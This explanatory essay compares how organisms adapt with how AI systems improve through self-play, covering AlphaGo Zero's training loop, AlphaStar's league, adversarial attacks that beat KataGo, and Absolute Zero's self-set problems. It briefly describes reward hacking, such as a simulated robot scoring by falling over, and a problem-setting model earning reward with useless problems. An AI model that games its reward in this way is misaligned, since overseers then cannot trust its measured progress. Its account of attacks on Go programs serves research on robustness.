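# Can AI adapt as living organisms do? Self-play, self-improvement and open-ended evolution

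## How organisms adapt, and what would count as the same in a machine

Adaptation is change that makes a system do better in its surroundings. Living things adapt in two ways. An individual learns or adjusts during its life, and a population changes over generations as some members leave more descendants than others. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems adapt too. A program can become a strong Go player by playing against copies of itself, a language model can practise on problems it writes itself, and a coding agent can edit its own code and keep the edits that help. Researchers have built all of these, and some now use AI systems to help train successor systems.

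It is hard to say whether any of this resembles what organisms do, partly because words like "evolve" and "self-improve" cover very different processes. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) point out in *Open-endedness* that a machine-learning run ends once the program has solved its problem or failed to, whereas evolution on Earth, which had no set problem to solve, has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. They call such a process open-ended.

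### Two timescales

A bacterium in a weak dose of antibiotic may switch on stress responses that help it tolerate the drug, while its genes stay the same. Over many divisions, a copying error in the DNA can make one cell resistant. That cell goes on dividing while its neighbours die, until the whole population is resistant, although no single cell learned anything. The quick change may also help the slow one to happen. *Emergence of Resistant Escherichia coli Mutants in Microfluidic On-Chip Antibiotic Gradients*, a study of bacteria in tiny channels, describes tolerance as a possible first step towards evolving resistance.

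Animals with brains adapt far more through learning, but their offspring don't inherit what they learn. A pianist's children still have to practise scales. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that new needs change an organism's body and that its offspring inherit the change. Biologists later rejected this as a general mechanism of evolution, as the review *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life* (2026) recounts. They replaced it with Charles Darwin's account, in which variation arises without regard to what the organism needs, and the environment then selects among the variants. Lamarck's idea works rather well for machines, because everything a program has learned can be copied to the next version in a file.

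Selection can also happen among cells within a single lifetime. A person's body has a great variety of immune cells, each making its own antibody, and when an invader arrives, the cells whose antibody fits it multiply. The person's children do not inherit the result.

### What evolution by natural selection requires

The geneticist Richard Lewontin used the immune system as one of many examples of selection at different levels of life. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, also gave what is probably the most cited short statement of Darwin's principle. It has three conditions:

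- Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Fitness is heritable: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

While these conditions hold, the population will change. They don't require DNA, and Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would also work. They don't require scarcity either. When two bacterial strains have more broth than they can use, selection still occurs if one divides faster. If they start in equal numbers and one doubles every day while the other doubles every two days, then after ten days the first has grown 1,024-fold and the second 32-fold. The faster strain now makes up 97% of the population, without having taken anything from the slower one.

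The third condition is too strict. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, but in the next generation height makes no difference to reproduction. The population becomes taller even though fitness is not heritable. Lewontin's 1980 wording avoids this problem by requiring only that the varying *trait* be partly heritable and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. But it doesn't cover the two strains in the broth, because every cell of either strain leaves exactly two offspring and the strains differ only in how soon. Godfrey-Smith argues that the short recipes are idealisations that treat generations as synchronised. The 1980 version is still the more useful one, as long as "more offspring" can also mean "offspring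 sooner".

Godfrey-Smith deliberately leaves out a condition many people would add, that variation must be random, because Darwinian evolution can work on variation that already leans towards improvement. In that case, selection explains less of the outcome. This matters for software because the edits a language model proposes to a program are not random.

### Selection with and without a chooser

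Breeders have transformed pigeons, sheep and dogs by choosing which animals reproduce. In the chapter *Natural Selection* of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin argued that something similar could happen in the wild with nobody choosing. More individuals are produced than can survive, and those with even a slight advantage have the best chance of reproducing. The process has no target. Variants that leave more descendants become more common, and a variant is "better" only in the sense that it leaves more descendants.

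A breeder has a target, and Darwin thought the results showed it. In his account, people select for traits they can see, "only for [their] own good", and feed long-beaked and short-beaked pigeons the same food, so beaks are not selected for how well they work in feeding. He passes on a report that more of the best short-beaked tumbler pigeons die in the egg than break out of it, and that fanciers help them hatch. The breed meets the fanciers' standard but would die out without their help.

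The boundary between natural and artificial selection is less sharp than this suggests. Darwin also described "unconscious" selection, in which owners keep their best dogs and so change the breed without intending to. Animals choose too, as when peahens choose peacocks. Godfrey-Smith therefore sees no theoretical divide between natural and artificial selection within biology, since many cases of natural selection involve preference and choice, and the three conditions apply to both. The distinction is still useful in practice for AI, because a breeder can change the standard for selection or stop selecting.

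### The machine's side

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of many simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from other units and sends on a result. Numbers called weights set how much each connection counts and store what the network has learned; a large language model has many billions of them. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the correct output, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

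Reinforcement learning is a form of training used when nobody can supply the right answer but the system's actions can be scored. The system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. When the reward comes only at the end of a long game, it is hard to tell which moves led to it, which is one reason the method needs so many games.

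A trained network usually runs inside a harness, the ordinary code that gives it tools, memory and a search procedure. A better harness can improve the system without changing the network's weights, much as a calculator improves an accountant's work.

All of these methods depend on an evaluator, which determines whether a change counts as an improvement. The evaluator may be the rules of a game, a suite of software tests, another model or a person. It often measures a stand-in for what people wanted, which makes reward hacking possible: a system can score well on the measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. When researchers let an optimiser change the body of a simulated walking robot as well as its controller, with no limits on the design, the optimiser produced an extremely tall robot that finished the course by falling over. Natural selection has no equivalent problem,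 because leaving descendants is not a stand-in for some further aim that a variant could miss.

### Five questions

To compare systems as different as a bacterium and a Go program, it helps to ask the same things of each:

1. What varies?
2. Who sets the task?
3. Who judges the result?
4. What is passed on?
5. Does the process of improvement itself improve?

"Who" may turn out to be nobody, or a piece of code.

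Bacteria facing an antibiotic vary mainly in their DNA, and the mutations do not arise in response to the drug. The classic evidence comes from work with a virus that kills bacteria, rather than an antibiotic. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) tested whether contact with the virus made a few cells resistant or whether those cells were already resistant. They grew many separate cultures, each from a few hundred cells at most, spread them on plates covered with the virus and counted the survivors.

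If contact with the virus caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant, and the variance of the counts should be about equal to their average. If resistance arose by mutation during growth, an early mutant would leave many descendants and a late one few, so the counts should vary much more. In one experiment with 87 cultures, the average was 28.6 resistant cells and the variance was 6,431. Twenty-nine cultures had none, and four had more than 200. So the resistant cells existed before the virus was added. Luria and Delbrück also used the share of cultures with no resistant cells to estimate the mutation rate. If mutations occur independently, that share is e<sup>−m</sup>, where m is the average number of mutations per culture. A third of the cultures had none, so m is about 1.1, which they converted to roughly three mutations per billion cells per division.

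Nobody sets bacteria a task when a doctor treats a patient with an antibiotic, but in a laboratory people set part of it. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* (2025) describes an experiment on large plates divided into zones, which contained 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the lowest dose that stops normal growth. The bacteria reached the strongest zone in 9 days with meropenem and 13 days with gentamicin. The researchers chose the drugs and the dose steps, and the steps matter because bacteria on similar plates failed to get across when the dose jumped straight from zero to the maximum. But nobody inspected the cells and picked winners; selection depended on whether a cell could grow where it was.

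Daughter cells inherit their parent's DNA. Bacteria can also acquire antibiotic resistance from neighbours through small loops of DNA called plasmids. *Spatial constraints determine the spread of plasmid-encoded antibiotic resistance between bacterial colonies* (Ramoneda, Vinod and colleagues, 2026) examines the spread of these plasmids between colonies.

In a long-running experiment, six of twelve *E. coli* populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times the ancestral rate, according to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. Most of those six later evolved lower rates, so faster mutation is evidently not always an advantage. Biologists still debate whether selection favors changes to the evolutionary process because they help later adaptation, as *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*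 notes.

The clearest demonstration that it can is *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025). For three years, the researchers required lineages of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, to switch by mutation between two forms, one that overproduces cellulose and builds a mat and one that does not. When a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage. One lineage evolved a repeated seven-letter stretch of DNA in a regulatory gene. Cells easily add or drop a unit when copying such a repeat, which turns the gene off or back on, and the mutation rate at that spot rose about 10,000-fold. As these repeat mutations appeared, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

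So the bacteria became better at evolving, without any foresight. The conditions were rather special, because the experimenters kept returning to the same two demands and selected whole lineages as well as cells. Most of the gain was readiness for changes that the lineage's ancestors had already faced, although Barnett and colleagues also found that lineages with the fast-mutating gene were more likely to gain other useful mutations.

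In self-play, a system learns by competing against current or earlier copies of itself. The famous example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go this way. The weights vary during training, and moves are chosen partly at random so that the games differ. Training adjusts the weights towards the play that won, rather than relying on random changes that happen to help.

People set the task by choosing Go and writing its rules into the program. Those rules also define what counts as winning, so a short piece of code can determine who won. The program has little opportunity for reward hacking because it is rewarded for winning at Go, which is exactly what the designers wanted.

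Each version passes all its weights to the next, so the next version inherits what it learned, much as Lamarck thought offspring inherit acquired traits. When a single network changes step by step, this is learning rather than evolution, because Lewontin's conditions require a population whose variants leave different numbers of offspring. Those conditions begin to hold if developers keep a pool of versions and copy the winners more often than the losers.

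On the fifth question the Go program does worse than the bacteria. Its opponent improves along with it, so the practice gets harder at about the right pace, which is an advantage over a fixed opponent. But the design of the network and the formula for adjusting the weights stay as people wrote them. Neither a version that plays at random nor one that beats world champions can devise a training method.

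### A fixed task and a better successor

"Self-improving AI" can therefore mean two things. One is getting better at a task that people have fixed, as the Go program does. The other is building a better successor, a new AI system that is designed or trained by an earlier one and replaces or outperforms it. To do that without human help, a system would have to decide what to change (the network, the training data, the harness), carry out the training, and judge whether the result is better. The last step is trivial for Go, but if a system is supposed to be good at research or at helping people, somebody or something has to construct the measure first, and reward hacking becomes a risk again.

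Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved system carries out the next round. It is *full* when no human is needed. An AI system that designs a better network has not started a loop if people begin the next round with the old designer. If the new system becomes the designer but people still choose the goals and approve the results, the loop is not full. Bacteria go through cycles of copying, testing and inheritance without help, but they do not design their offspring. Full recursive self-improvement would require a system that works without help and also designs its successor. Even then, improvement might not accelerate, because each successor could be better at everything people use it for without being better at making the next one.

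## Self-play in games, from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, and where it stops

Programs learned by playing themselves long before AlphaGo Zero. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers (draughts) program that scored a position by adding up features such as the difference in pieces, each multiplied by a coefficient. Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha adjusted its coefficients during the game, while Beta kept its own fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's coefficients for the next game. Samuel expected that a program practising against itself might get stuck, so if Alpha lost several times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest coefficient to zero to force a change.

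In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used a small neural network instead of Samuel's formula. His program, TD-Gammon, estimated each side's chance of winning at backgammon. After every move, training shifted the previous estimate a little towards the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. After 1.5 million games against itself, one version finished within a point of Bill Robertie, a former world champion, over 40 games. The dice probably helped, because they pushed the games into positions the program would never have chosen.

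Go has no dice, and it is a much larger game, with about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Chess programs could judge positions with handwritten formulas, but nobody found a good formula for Go, where a stone's worth can depend on stones across the whole board. Self-play alone did not solve this problem. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) mentions two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that learned Go from games against themselves and only reached a weak amateur level.

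### AlphaGo and the human games it started from

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a top professional at Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, first trained a policy network to imitate human experts by predicting their moves, then improved it through self-play. DeepMind also trained a separate value network to predict who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the policy network to suggest moves worth considering and the value network to help evaluate the resulting positions. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and in March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

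The most famous moment of the Lee match was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Hardly any professional would have played there at that stage, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. The policy network, trained on human games, put the probability that a human would play the move at about 1 in 10,000. The search selected it anyway because it led to positions that scored well, and AlphaGo won the game. Self-play and search had taken the program beyond the human play it had learned from. But Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally improbable, after which the program played badly.

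### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Its single neural network takes a position *s* (where the stones are now and where they were over the last few moves) and produces two outputs, *p* and *v*. The first is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, that serves as a first guess at what to play. The second is a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player to move. The network's weights start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

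Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. For every move in every position it has explored, the search keeps three numbers:

- *P*, the probability that the network gave the move at first sight.
- *N*, how many times the search has tried the move.
- *Q*, the average value of the positions that the move has led to.

Each pass of the search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*, where

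*U* = *c* × *P* × √(total tries of all moves in this position) / (1 + *N*)

*U* is a bonus for moves that look promising and have hardly been tried. It shrinks as *N* grows, so the search keeps choosing a move only if its average stays high. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. When a pass reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search includes the result in the average of every move along the path. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 passes per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

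The program then converts the counts into a second list of probabilities, *π*. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks moves in proportion to how often the search tried them, and after that it plays the most-tried move. It also adds random noise to the network's first guesses for the current position, so that the search may try any legal move. Like the dice in TD-Gammon, the noise helps the program explore a wider range of play.

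At the end of the game, a piece of code applies the scoring rules and records the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position from the game goes into the training data together with its *π* and *z*. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs were from those targets:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + a penalty on large weights

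The squared term measures the error in predicting the winner. The sum runs over all moves and is smallest when the network's initial move probabilities *p* equal the search's probabilities *π*. The penalty makes it harder for the network to memorise individual games.

The important step is training *p* towards *π*. *π* is usually better than *p* because the search looks ahead, so the network usually has a somewhat stronger player to imitate. It learns to predict, without searching, what the search needed 1,600 passes to find, and the next search starts from this better prediction. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network as the source of training games.

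### One search and one update

Suppose a position has only three legal moves, A, B and C, and the search has made 16 passes. With *c* = 1, the square root is 4 and the formula gives:

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The network initially rated A highest, but B has done better so far, so the next pass follows B. If that pass reaches a new position worth 0.6 to the player choosing the move, B's average rises to (5 × 0.30 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.35, and its count rises to 6. If the averages then stay the same, the counts after 100 passes will be about 20 for A, 79 for B and 1 for C, so *π* is 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01.

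Suppose the program plays B and eventually wins, but the network had put *v* at 0.1. The error in predicting the winner is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The term for the moves, using natural logarithms, is −(0.20 × ln 0.6 + 0.79 × ln 0.3 + 0.01 × ln 0.1) = 1.08. Without the penalty, the loss is the sum of these two terms, 1.89. If an update changes the outputs to *p* = (0.55, 0.36, 0.09) and *v* = 0.2, the loss falls to 0.64 + 0.95 = 1.59, and the next search of a similar position will give B a larger bonus from the start.

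Real updates are much smaller, and each averages over 2,048 positions. The averaging matters because one win is weak evidence about B. The opponent may have blundered 50 moves later.

### What self-play achieved

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's neural-network chips, while its opponent used 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

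Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, long zigzag captures that human beginners understand almost immediately.

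*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero allowed for draws and no longer relied on Go's symmetry. It also dropped the 55% test and updated a single network continually. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, but it used 5,000 chips to generate games. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program that people had refined for years, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

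DeepMind used the same method to master three games, but it trained a separate network from scratch for each one, so nothing the chess network learned carried over to shogi.

AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game to look ahead, since its search had to compute the board after each move it considered. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learned its own model of how a game unfolds and used that model to search. It matched the earlier results in board games and also set records on Atari video games, where the player has no rule book. But it still got the legal moves in the actual position, and the winner, from a game that people had programmed.

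| Program | Learned from human games? | Needed the rules to look ahead? | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | No | No | Go, chess, shogi, Atari |

### Why it works, and what people fixed

Board games suit self-play unusually well. Their rules determine the result of each game exactly, and a computer can play them quickly without wearing out any equipment. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, whereas a professional might play a few thousand serious games in a career.

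Self-play also wastes far fewer games, because a program playing a copy of itself wins about half the time however strong it becomes. A program that wins 99% of its games against a fixed opponent has to play about 100 to find one that exposes a mistake, and a beginner who loses every game learns just as slowly.

Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Its network scored 3,055 on the Elo scale when it played its first guess, and 5,185 with search. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about 75% of games. The network alone was weaker than the AlphaGo of 2015, and most of the strength it gained in training came from search.

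Besides the game and the reward, people set the whole learning algorithm, including the loss function, the search formula and the schedule for how fast the weights change. They matched AlphaGo Zero's network to the 19 × 19 grid, built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference, and used an automatic procedure to tune the constants in its search. People specified less for AlphaZero and MuZero, but the programs never changed any of what people had specified.

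### Going round in circles

A program can beat its previous version without getting better at the game. For example, a program might learn rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest version. Version 1 always plays rock, so version 2 learns to always play paper. Version 3 then beats version 2 with scissors, and version 4 beats version 3 with rock, which makes it the same player as version 1.

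One remedy is to train against the whole history of opponents, a method called fictitious play. Rock comes first again, and the best reply is paper. The history is now half rock and half paper, so paper is still the best choice, since it beats one and ties with the other. After one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper. If the program switches to scissors, it keeps playing it until the history contains three of them, when rock does just as well. Each run is longer than the last, but over the whole history the shares of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each.

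A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each will break even on average against anyone. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy in fictitious play always approaches an equilibrium, but the latest strategy may not. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest strategy is always a single move, so an opponent who knows which move it is can beat it every time.

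Go seemed largely free of this problem. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the swings its makers had expected from earlier research. But the problem is common in the video game StarCraft II, where players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. An army that easily beats one opponent's may be helpless against another's.

### AlphaStar's league

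AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, trained against a population of opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained its networks to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to rank above 84% of human players. Starting from nothing was impractical because AlphaStar has about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step, and a random player will practically never carry out the thousands of steps needed to build an air force and use it well. In a simplified test, a version that never saw human games was rated 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 603 for the game's built-in "Elite" computer opponent.

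After imitation came the league, a growing collection of frozen past players and three kinds of player still in training:

- *Main agents* are the ones meant to become good at the game. They practise against themselves and against past players from the whole league.
- *Main exploiters* play only against main agents and look for their weaknesses. They don't have to be good at anything else.
- *League exploiters* look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

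An exploiter that has found a weakness joins the league as a frozen player, which the main agents must then learn to beat. Main exploiters then restart from the imitation network, and league exploiters sometimes do too. These restarts keep the exploiters from all settling on the same strategy.

The league usually picks past opponents for a main agent in proportion to (1 − *x*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *x* is the agent's chance of winning and *k* sets how strongly to favour the hard ones. This wastes fewer games on opponents the agent already beats than playing them all equally often would. Suppose the agent beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With *k* = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays the hardest opponent in 71% of these games and the easiest in 1%. Exploiters that are struggling use *x*(1 − *x*) instead, which favours opponents near their own level. With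 the same win rates, they would play the three opponents 18%, 50% and 32% of the time.

Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 AI players. On the public server, where opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, the final version ranked above 99.8% of active players. The experiments also show that an agent trained by plain self-play can earn a good rating while forgetting a lot about how to beat its past versions. In the simplified setting, plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for self-play mixed with hard past opponents. But its win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture.

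The league made AlphaStar harder to exploit, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous games don't measure how it would do against people who could study it and play it repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more direct test in a two-player game. Researchers froze trained players, including some trained in leagues, then trained a new program solely to beat each one. The league-trained players were generally harder to beat than a player that had trained alone, but the new program eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

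A league is not always necessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program trained by self-play alone, without human games or a population, for a strategy game where players also have to act on partial information. The program held first place on the public one-on-one ladder over two months and beat the strongest humans. Whether plain self-play is enough seems to depend on how many cycles the game has, which is hard to know in advance.

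### Weak programs that beat KataGo

Self-play left a serious gap even in Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept a copy of KataGo fixed and trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but they couldn't read its weights and had to win by legal moves.

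Their first program tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The program won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A small change to when KataGo could pass stopped the trick completely.

In the next, more serious attack, the program got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99% almost until the capture, often dropping only one move before. The attack won 97% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

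The attacking program is bad at Go. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Some researchers had expected such rock-paper-scissors cycles to fade away at this level of play. A member of the research team, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose.

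KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker, but the attacker won again after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on ring positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. New attackers defeated all three.

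| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
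| Go program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences meant that attackers needed more training, and more search helped KataGo. The attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

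But every defence worked much better against the attacks it had trained on than against slightly different ones. People who have seen one ring can defend against a longer one, or one with other stones inside it, but KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general idea. A different attack led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which it could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network searching 512 positions per move.

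Self-play itself is the most likely cause of the weakness. The vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, had the same weakness as KataGo's convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. This counts against the suggestion by KataGo's developer that convolution made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program whose only opponent shares its strengths and habits has little reason to explore. If neither copy can attack a ring, neither loses games by misjudging one, and millions more games won't help. But they can't rule out a deeper problem with neural networks in general. They suggest training against a population of opponents as a possible remedy, though they haven't tried it. Training a Go program of similar strength this way would be a good test of their explanation.

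People have still not caught up with KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, but he began each game with a two-stone advantage, which Son (2026), in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, put at about 18 points. Son quoted Shin as saying that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Reports of his wins describe careful territorial play and a fight in the centre, and do not mention the ring trick.

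The result was still a surprise. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) notes that some analysts had thought six stones might be necessary. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Three games are also too few to measure the gap well, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with two stones.

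### Perfect play is an end point

Even a program that overcame every cycle and blind spot would reach a point where it could not improve its result against the best possible opponent. Go, chess and checkers are finite, since their rules prevent endless play, and nothing in them is hidden or random. One could therefore, in principle, work backwards from the final positions and label every position as a win, a loss or a draw with best play on both sides. A player that never turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, is playing perfectly. If the starting position is a draw, further training cannot make that player win against an equally perfect opponent.

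Games with hidden information also have an end point, but the best strategy may have to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result, and no strategy can guarantee a better one.

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so the limit that Samuel's program was improving towards is now known. Go on the full board is far too large to solve this way, but small boards give an idea of what reaching that limit might look like. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a large collection of KataGo's analyses of openings on a 9 × 9 board. Most lines that an earlier version judged to be draws stayed draws in the new one, and the estimates for many inferior moves came closer to 0% or 100%. Much of the analysis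 is settling down, although some estimates changed a lot and none of them are proofs.

A perfect player could still get better at beating imperfect ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy wins only as often as it loses against someone who always plays rock, while playing paper would win every time. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that learned to exploit several kinds of weak opponent in two small forms of poker while remaining competitive against equilibrium play. Shin noticed a similar gap in KataGo, which "doesn't take desperate risks" when it is behind. That would make sense for a program that has practised against its equals, because a gamble that depends on a blunder rarely works against an equally strong opponent.

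So self-play can go well beyond human ability and still be heading toward a fixed endpoint. This is true even if we call AlphaGo open-ended for as long as it keeps finding moves that surprise people. Changing the endpoint requires changing the game, for instance by letting players alter their surroundings or by generating new worlds for them.

One model can also set problems for another, but this gives up the zero-sum structure that makes self-play in Go dependable. In Go, a player can raise its score only by beating its opponent. A problem-setter may be able to earn its reward with problems that teach the solver nothing useful. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that progress stops when this happens.

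## Language models that set their own problems

A language model can learn mathematics or programming through reinforcement learning if something can check its answers. People usually write or collect the problems, and a model that solves one every time has nothing more to learn from it. A program learning Go doesn't need new problems, because a better opponent makes the same game harder.

Since 2025, several research groups have had language models write their own problems. A proposer sets the problems, a solver attempts them, and training improves both. Unlike Go, this setup has no rules that decide a winner, so the designers must supply a way to check each answer and a reward that pushes the proposer towards useful problems.

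### The loop in Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model for both roles and the programming language Python as the evaluator. Each problem has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. Take a program that squares the digits of a number and adds the squares, so that 34 gives 25:

- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and 34, and must predict 25.
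- In *abduction*, it sees the program and 25, and must find an input that gives 25. The answer 34 is correct, but so are 43 and 5.
- In *induction*, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write a program that also works on hidden examples.

A round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposer looks at several earlier problems and writes a different one. For deduction and abduction, this means a program and an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
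2. Python runs the program. The system rejects any program that crashes, uses certain risky software packages or gives different results on two runs. Otherwise, Python's result becomes the correct output and the problem joins a stored collection.
3. The same model, now the solver, attempts the problem, and Python checks its answers.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

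The proposer doesn't have to supply the answer to its own problem, because Python computes it. The collection started with a single program that returned its input unchanged.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

The proposer's reward for a problem equals the share of attempts the solver fails, except that a problem the solver never solves earns 0. A problem solved 25% of the time therefore earns 0.75, and one solved 50% of the time earns 0.5. This formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the solver still sometimes solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With 20 attempts, a single success would earn the proposer 0.95, even if it was a lucky guess.

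### Four other evaluators

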